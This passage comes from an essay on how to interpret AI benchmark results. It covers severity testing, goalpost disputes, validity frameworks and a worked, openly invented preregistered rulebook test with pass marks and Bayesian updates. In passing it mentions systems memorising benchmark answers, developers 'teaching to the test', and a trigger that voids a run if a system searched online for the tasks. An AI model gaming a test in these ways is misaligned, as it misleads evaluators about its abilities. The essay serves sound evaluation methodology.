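2. If the claim were false, it would very probably not have agreed with them so well.

Mayo calls the probability in the second condition the severity of the test. Apple's broad claim about reasoning easily meets the first condition, since every model collapsed on large puzzles, but it does badly on the second. A model with a perfectly general method for the Tower of Hanoi would still almost always fail on ten disks if it got one move in a hundred wrong. The test would therefore almost certainly have produced the same collapse even if the claim were false. Apple's narrower claim, that accuracy on long exact solutions falls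 steeply, passed a much more severe test, because a model without that weakness would have kept solving the puzzles.

Astra's 99.9% is strong evidence that it can play small, unfamiliar games about as efficiently as ordinary people. A model that couldn't do this would very probably have scored far lower, as every model had in March, because the games were private and the software cut off slow players. The main doubt is whether Astra had trained on so many similar games that these weren't really unfamiliar. The score is weak evidence that Astra can learn anything a person can learn, because a system that was good only at small games with fixed rules would have scored just as well.

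Mayo's condition also shows why explanations invented after a result deserve less trust. Whatever happens, somebody can propose that, in the statistician George Barnard's words, "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". That hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1, so no other hypothesis can have a higher likelihood. Mayo objects that a person who searches for a well-fitting explanation after seeing the data will probably find one even if it is false. Many Bayesians disagree, and hold that once the data are in, it doesn't matter when someone thought of the hypothesis. They can still give an explanation tailored to the data a low prior probability, but readers have more reason to trust that probability if someone set it before the result.

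The Olympiad bet, which used a likelihood ratio, avoided this problem because Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their probabilities years before the medal. But Mayo also objects that a likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses someone put forward, and this does apply to the bet. Yudkowsky's 16% beat Christiano's 8% by two to one, but a third forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky by about three to one. The gold medal favoured Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's, but it didn't show that either had a good model of AI progress.

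An objection raised after the results are known can still pass a severe test. Until the scores were public, nobody pointed out that some of Apple's river puzzles were impossible. But a search program that goes through every possible position would have found a solution if one existed, so the objection passed a test it would have failed had it been false. The timing of an objection hardly matters when people can check it directly, and matters most when they can only judge how plausible it is.

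### Moved goalposts and overclaims

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a common complaint about sceptics from the writer's friend, who suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike and that the goalposts shift each time AI improves. That may well be true, but it is a guess about what people would have said. Showing that someone moved a goalpost requires a named person's earlier standard, a system that met it, and that person's refusal to accept the result. Hofstadter's case has all three, and his refusal was reasonable.

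In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 defends some of these changes as "false summits", abilities that seemed sufficient for understanding or creativity until a language model had them. This describes chess well, since Deep Blue's success taught people something about the game. But critics could use the metaphor to justify any number of revisions, because they can always say there is a higher peak ahead. Their defense is more convincing when they also say what ability would be sufficient.

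*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) describes how reasonable doubts can add up to an unreasonable position. It is about AI systems' reports of their own inner states, but the argument also applies to test scores. Caution about training effects and high standards of evidence are both sensible, yet together they can leave no result that would change a sceptic's mind. The Winograd scores show how easily this happens, because each was open to at least one objection about giveaways, coaching or memorised items. A sceptic may use all of these objections, but should then describe a result to which none would apply.

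*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a current example of scepticism, argues that inferring general abilities from benchmarks depends entirely on whether the benchmarks are valid. It cites an audit in which models reproduced some of a software benchmark's reference solutions from memory. The audit is a good reason to discount scores on that benchmark, but a weak reason to discount Astra's score on private games. It gives no reason to discount Astra's results on two Erdős conjectures, because nobody had settled them before and there was no published answer to memorise. If a benchmark isn't valid, low scores on it also can't show that a model lacks an ability.

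Developers tend to err by overclaiming. *Rigor in AI* (2025) contrasts two conclusions from one benchmark score: that a system can solve textbook linear algebra questions accurately, and that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The second conclusion requires a definition of expert reasoning and evidence that the benchmark measures it. A developer who announces the second when the score supports only the first makes the same kind of mistake as a critic who infers a general inability to reason from a failed puzzle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states the rule for both, that a single test result can neither establish nor disprove an ability. It also warns that comparisons between people and models can be uneven when only the people get instructions and practice trials.

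A company selling a model wants its scores to look impressive, but in a safety report it may prefer the same scores to look harmless. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, guards against this by calling for each report to state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also disclose whether the developer had registered this interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. The same rule could apply to other abilities and to people other than developers. Under it, Brockman would have had to say what score would have persuaded him that Astra was not AGI, and a sceptic would have to say what score would show that it was.

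ARC Prize has taken both sides on whether high scores on its puzzles show reasoning or practice, sometimes in the same document. *ARC-AGI-3* credits ARC-AGI-1 with detecting fluid reasoning when it arrived in o1 and o3. It also says ARC Prize believes that reasoning models trained on so many similar puzzles that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 could no longer test whether they adapt. These statements may be true of different models, since the evidence of training comes from Gemini 3, which came about a year after o3. But OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles too, so if practice casts doubt on Gemini 3's score, it casts some doubt on o3's as well.

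## How to write the claim, warrants and rebuttals before the test is run

ARC Prize could have avoided that inconsistency by writing down, before o3's run, how much training on similar puzzles would lead it to discount a score. Several published frameworks for benchmark makers describe what such a document should contain. Their contents largely overlap, but few require the document to be written before the result is known.

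### What the frameworks ask for, and when

Benchmark makers often publish too little to support their claims. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned abilities whose meaning researchers dispute. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with evidence that they measured the ability, and only 16% with error estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. The paper offers a checklist for makers to use early in the design and again when they interpret results, and suggests publishing the answers as an appendix. However, readers of the appendix can't tell which answers were written before the results were known.

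In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) say that a claim should be explicit and should specify whether it concerns something directly measurable or a construct, because a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. People have used its scores to support claims about abilities ranging from answering multiple-choice questions in three sciences to general reasoning that goes beyond human specialisms.

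A researcher can use this framework to design a test for a claim, or to find a claim that an existing score supports. The second use is helpful because most people who cite a benchmark had no part in making it, but it also lets a developer who already knows the score pick the most flattering claim that fits.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a four-step process that similarly lets researchers revise their claim. They define the inference they want to draw, specify the conditions under which it holds, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence. They then validate the narrower inference in the same way. One of the paper's case studies is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years to measure progress. When other researchers rebuilt the collection by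 the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore give up the claim that ImageNet error rates hold for image classification in general, but keep the claim about rankings.

Falling back on the narrower claim is justified there because the rankings also hold on several other collections of photographs. A new reasoning benchmark with one headline result has no such independent evidence to support a narrower claim.

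In the framework from *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), benchmark makers decide which systems the benchmark is for, who will use it, and how those users should interpret the results before they design anything. They then describe, justify and support their choices about the capabilities to measure, the pool of test items, how to prepare each system for the items, which items to select, and how to score the answers. A worksheet of 20 questions guides them through this. But people can also complete the worksheet for a benchmark that is years old, so a finished worksheet doesn't show when the makers made their decisions.

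*When benchmark inferences do not compose* asks evaluators to complete a declaration before they open the final holdout, the cases kept back for the decisive test. The declaration names one claim, the differences that could defeat it, who can supply evidence about each, and which results would support the claim, defeat it or leave it unresolved. In the paper's invented legal example, a firm must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of memos still have a serious defect after a lawyer's review. One defective memo in 200 supports the claim, because the upper confidence limit on the true rate is 2.35%. Two in 200 raise that limit to 3.11% and leave the claim unresolved, though without the written rule most people would probably have called that result a success.

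Two reporting standards ask about timing but don't require benchmark makers to commit in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a public, dated plan set out the intended claims before anyone built the evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose whether they chose their score ranges before or after the run. AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration either, as *Reproducibility* (2025) points out.

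### An invented test of 200 tasks

The example below and all its figures are invented. Researchers write 200 reasoning tasks and show them to nobody. Each task gives a page of made-up rules, such as the inheritance law of an imaginary island or the scoring of an imaginary sport, and asks a question with one right answer under those rules. There are ten tasks for each of 20 kinds of rulebook. In a pilot, adults answered 80% of such questions correctly.

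The document starts with the claims that people might make about a system that does well, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Claim | Warrant | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The system solves more than 80% of tasks like these | The 200 tasks are a fair sample of what the writers' instructions produce, and the system has not seen them | The system also takes 100 fresh tasks, which the writers produce after the developer has frozen the model |
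| It gets its answers from the rules on the page | A system that uses the rules will change its answer when a changed rule requires it | For 100 of the tasks there is a twin with one rule altered and a different answer. The system must get both versions right in at least 60 pairs |
| It can apply unfamiliar rules in everyday documents | Systems that do better on invented rulebooks also do better on real ones | Ten systems answer 60 questions about newly issued warranties, parking rules and tenancy terms. The two sets of scores must correlate at 0.7 or more, and this system must get at least 48 questions right |
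| It can reason in general | Differences in general reasoning ability produce the differences in score | None. No score on this test will be enough |

The researchers set the pass mark at 170 out of 200, the lowest score that a system that really solves 80% of such tasks would reach by luck less than 5% of the time. Such a system would average 160, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 5.7. The calculation treats the tasks as independent. If systems tend to get all ten tasks of one kind right or all ten wrong, luck plays a larger part and the mark should be higher. A pilot with older models would show whether they do.

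The mark of 60 pairs also comes from arithmetic. A system that gets 85 of the 100 originals and 85 of their twins right makes 30 errors, which can spoil at most 30 pairs, so it gets at least 70 pairs entirely right. A system that ignores the altered rule gets no pairs entirely right. The mark is 60 rather than 70 to allow for some bad luck.

The check on everyday documents needs ten systems because a single system provides only one pair of scores, which can't show whether one score predicts the other. A company that only wants to know whether a system can interpret the company's warranties can test it on those warranties instead of the rulebooks. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* calls this replacement, because the direct evidence takes the place of the longer argument from a benchmark.

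One objection to committing in advance is that words like "reasoning" are too vague. This is a good objection to the claim about general reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka would require a theory of the ability and of its relation to other abilities before anyone attributed it to a system, and no agreed theory of machine reasoning exists. The document includes the claim anyway, so that nobody can later present a high score as proving the claim or a low score as refuting it. The other three claims avoid the problem because they are about results that anyone can observe. Where a disputed word is unavoidable, Bean and colleagues suggest at least saying what it excludes, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

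### Rebuttals that take effect by themselves

Anyone can attach the caveat "the tasks may have leaked" to any score. It becomes useful when the document specifies what observation would show a leak and how the result would then be treated.

| Rebuttal | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks leaked | The system's percentage on the fresh tasks is more than 10 points lower than on the original ones, after subtracting any drop in people's scores | The original score no longer counts. The fresh tasks decide, with a pass mark of 87 out of 100 |
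| The developer trained for the test | The system does more than 15 points worse on five unannounced kinds of rulebook than on the 15 announced kinds | The claims cover only the announced kinds |
| The answer key is wrong | Two of three checkers, who have seen no system's answers, reject it | The researchers drop the task for every system and keep the pass mark at 85% |
| The software got in the way | It cut off or lost more than five answers | The researchers fix the fault and rerun those tasks once |
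| The system had outside help | The logs show that it searched for the tasks online or that a person stepped in | The run is void |

The allowance for people's scores comes from the ImageNet case. The drop in scores on the rebuilt photographs was smaller for newer models, which suggests that it wasn't caused by years of tuning to the originals, since newer models had had more time to benefit from that tuning. The researchers who rebuilt the collection concluded that the new photographs differed from the old ones in subtle ways. Fresh rulebooks could likewise turn out harder by accident, so a group of people has to take both sets of tasks. The pass mark for the fresh tasks is higher, at 87%, because luck affects the score more with 100 tasks than with 200.

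Publishing a criterion also tells developers what to train for. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a company that uses a poor measure to guide its training may only be "teaching to the test". According to Bean and colleagues, a field can overfit a popular benchmark even when everyone acts in good faith, because it keeps the methods that happen to suit that benchmark. The researchers therefore publish only a hash of the tasks and keep five kinds of rulebook secret until the run, though they publish the claims, marks and triggers in full.

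A determined developer could still generate thousands of kinds of rulebook and cover the secret ones by chance. The claim about everyday documents would still hold if this training also made the system good at warranties and tenancy terms, because the system would have learned the ability the researchers wanted to measure. Such extensive training would be a serious objection to a claim like Chollet's about how little experience a system needs, but this document makes no such claim.

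### Fixing the test conditions

If the document leaves a condition open, people can later blame or credit that condition for the result. The document therefore specifies the model version, the exact instructions, one attempt per task, a limit on tokens and cost, and the version of the grading program. The system runs with its maker's normal memory settings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. This would expose the kind of search that Thomas and colleagues simulated.

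The system may write and run code because the claims are about the whole system, and someone who asks it about a parking rule would also have the code tool. A claim about the model alone would require a run without tools. Webb's team and Apple's researchers made opposite choices about allowing code, and each choice suited what that group meant by the ability.

Before the test begins, the system has to solve 20 warm-up tasks. These tasks, such as copying out rule 14, use full-length rulebooks and the required answer format but need hardly any reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately, so that a formatting problem isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. If the system fails the warm-up, the researchers repair the set-up before any score exists, which is much easier than arguing afterwards about whether the software caused a low score.

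### What each score will mean

| Result | What the signatories will conclude | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 170 or more, at least 60 pairs right, no trigger met | The system solves such tasks more reliably than the adults in the pilot, and gets its answers from the rules | The questions on real documents decide whether the claim extends to everyday use |
| 170 or more, but fewer than 60 pairs right | The system solves such tasks, but there is no good evidence that it uses the rules | The researchers publish the pairs it failed and make neither of the broader claims |
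| 151 to 169 | Unresolved | Another attempt requires 200 new tasks and a new document |
| 150 or fewer | This system, under these conditions, solves fewer than 80% of such tasks | Nobody may blame the format, memory or answer key unless a trigger was met |

The middle row is the most likely to cause trouble. A score of 165 is 82.5%, which is above the adult average, but a system no better than the adults would score 165 or more about one time in five. A developer tempted to announce that its system had beaten people would be wrong to do so, and a sceptic would be equally wrong to treat 165 as a failure. If both sides expect a score in this range, they should write more tasks before the test, since four times as many would halve the margin of error.

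A low score counts against this system only. Concluding that something can't be done takes much more evidence, as Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case study shows. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes in the lives of American teenagers, including their school grades and whether their households had faced hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for any outcome was 0.23. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes were simply unpredictable, but the data covered only 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each, and later interviews turned up important facts that the survey had missed. One child, for example, did better at school than predicted because of strong support from outside her immediate family. Even if every available system scored below 150 on the rulebooks,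 researchers would have to rule out similar gaps before concluding that language models can't apply unfamiliar rules.

Other researchers have already tied results to conclusions in this way. In STREAM's sample table, a score below 60% on a laboratory test counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, but a score of 60% or more counts as only some evidence that it has the skill. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, registered "framing maps" that set out in advance what its abstract would say for each range of possible results.

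### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the system has the ability to apply unfamiliar rules, in the test and elsewhere. A system with the ability would pass 80% of the time, and one without it would pass 10% of the time. If the tasks can't have leaked, then after a pass

P(ability | pass) = 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77

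Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the tasks leaked, and that 90% of systems pass a leaked test whether or not they have the ability. The pass rates become

- with the ability: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83
- without the ability: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

and the result is

P(ability | pass) = 0.3 × 0.83 / (0.3 × 0.83 + 0.7 × 0.34) = 0.249 / 0.487 = 0.51

The possibility of a leak hardly changes how often a capable system passes, but it more than triples how often an incapable one does. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence that a system is capable.

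Testing the system on fresh tasks fixes this. Suppose the fresh tasks work as well as the original ones would have without a leak, and a system that passes clean tasks once would do so again. If the original tasks leaked, the first pass gave no evidence of the ability, but a pass on the fresh tasks is eight times as likely with the ability as without it (0.8 against 0.1). If they didn't leak, the first pass already had that ratio and the second adds nothing. The ratio is eight to one either way, so a reader who sees the system pass the fresh tasks returns to 0.77 without having to find out whether the original tasks leaked.

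| What the reader knows | Probability that the system has the ability |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| It passed, and a leak was impossible | 0.77 |
| It passed, with a 30% chance of a leak | 0.51 |
| It then passed the fresh tasks too | 0.77 |
| It then failed the fresh tasks | 0.09 |

The check is risky for a developer. On these figures, a system that has passed the original test has about a 62% chance of passing the fresh tasks, and failing them would leave it worse off than before it took any test.

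The same calculation can account for rebuttals that nobody thought of if readers reserve some probability for an unknown fault. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance of a fault that lets 90% of systems pass. A pass then makes the probability that the claim is true 0.66 instead of 0.77, even when the listed checks have ruled out a leak. Readers who find 10% too low can use another figure, but should choose it before seeing the score.

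The pass rates of 0.8 and 0.1 are judgements too, and writing them down can expose a disagreement while there is still time to act on it. Suppose Ann, the believer in the earlier example about journalists, thinks it 60% likely that the system has the ability, and Bob, the doubter, thinks it 10% likely. If they both accept the two pass rates, a pass on clean tasks should raise Ann's estimate to 92% and Bob's to 47%. But Bob may think that a system without the ability would still pass 60% of the time, because invented rulebooks resemble thousands of real ones on the web. Then a pass would raise his estimate only to 13%. That is a reasonable position to hold beforehand, and the researchers now know that the test won't persuade him. They should ask him what kind of rulebook he would find harder to explain away, and write some like that.

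### Getting both sides to sign

Psychologists call this arrangement an adversarial collaboration. People who disagree design a study together and record what each expects before they see any data. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), a template for such projects, cites earlier ones on subjects as different as loss aversion and envy.

One of the largest adversarial collaborations compared two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain's cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory attributes it to information being broadcast across the brain, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex at the front. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) includes a chart that gives a verdict on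 each theory for each possible finding. It distinguishes clear failures from negative findings that might be due to the limits of the methods. Leading proponents of both theories, including Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, co-wrote the paper.

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They used a third of the sample to settle the analysis and the rest for the final test. Some predictions of each theory held up, but other results seriously challenged both theories. The back of the cortex lacked the sustained synchronization that integrated information theory had predicted. The workspace theory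 had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but the researchers mostly didn't find one.

The agreement did not oblige anyone to abandon a theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could keep the mathematical core and change their account of where in the brain it operates. The group had also agreed beforehand that some predictions mattered less than others. For instance, integrated information theory would not suffer much if its prediction about reading the content of experience from brain signals failed. This is fair if both sides agree to it in advance, but it means Ann and Bob should each name at least one result that would count against the belief they care about most. Otherwise each could lose every prediction and concede nothing. A more recent project, *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, has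 the leaders of rival theories register their predictions for a Bayesian comparison. Ann and Bob's percentages would allow roughly the same thing.

Ann, Bob, the researchers who made the test, the system's developer, and a referee with no stake in the result all sign the rulebook. Bob should write the first draft of the rebuttals, because he has the strongest motive to find them. By signing, the developer confirms that the test conditions are a fair way to run its system. If OpenAI had been asked to sign the conditions for ARC-AGI-3, it would have had a reason in March to check how the software handled its models' reasoning. Instead, it checked four months later because of the low score.

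A critic who hasn't signed the document can still reject the pass mark the day after a system reaches it. But readers can use the document to ask him which warrant he rejects, and whether he would have rejected it after a score of 120. The researchers can also invite comments for a month before the run and publish them with dates. Someone who raised an objection before the run deserves more attention than someone who discovered it afterwards.

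### Rules for changing the document

A document that nobody could amend would force people to defend a mistake. STREAM accepts that new factors may come to light and lets developers change a registered interpretation as long as they acknowledge it. The rulebook document has stricter rules as the result gets closer:

- **Before the run:** the signatories may change anything they all agree on. Each change carries a date and a reason, and the old wording stays visible.
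- **During the run:** only the referee may make changes, without seeing any scores, and only to repair a fault that stops the test from working.
- **After the scores are out:** nobody may change the claims, marks or outcome table. New objections go on a dated list beside the original conclusion, each with a check that could settle it.

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) shows how to keep such a record. Its plan was frozen on 3 October 2026 with a timestamp and a hash, and a ledger dates every later change. The paper also discloses that three of the training runs in one experiment took place before the freeze and ten after, so readers can discount the early ones.

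Some objections raised after the test can be settled without a new experiment. If someone shows that a rulebook contradicts itself, so that its question has no answer, the three checkers can confirm this in minutes and the researchers drop the task under the existing rule. But if someone argues after a pass that the invented laws were too much like real ones, finding out whether they're right requires stranger rulebooks and another run. Until then, the original conclusion stands with the objection printed next to it. If the signatories come to accept the objection, they write it into the next document as a rebuttal with its own trigger.

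### The work involved

Many benchmark makers would reasonably refuse to carry out the full design, which needs 400 tasks (200 original, 100 fresh and 100 twins). If each takes an hour and a half to write and check, that is 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person, before anyone recruits people for the comparison or writes questions about warranties.

Some of this work is needed only for the broader claims. The twins account for 150 of the 600 hours, and the questions on real documents would add more. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that a broad conclusion takes a lot of work to support because it covers a lot, and that evaluators with less time should claim less. It adds that software can do much of the clerical work, such as filling in and comparing records, but that deciding which defeaters are plausible still takes expertise.

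A small team could keep the 200 tasks, the 100 fresh ones and the pass mark, and drop the twins and the questions on real documents. Writing and checking the tasks would still take 450 hours, but the written commitment would fit on a page, with one claim, the rebuttals about leaks and wrong answers, and three rows for high, middling and low scores. The team would then have to leave out any claim about how the system finds its answers or what it can do with a tenancy agreement.
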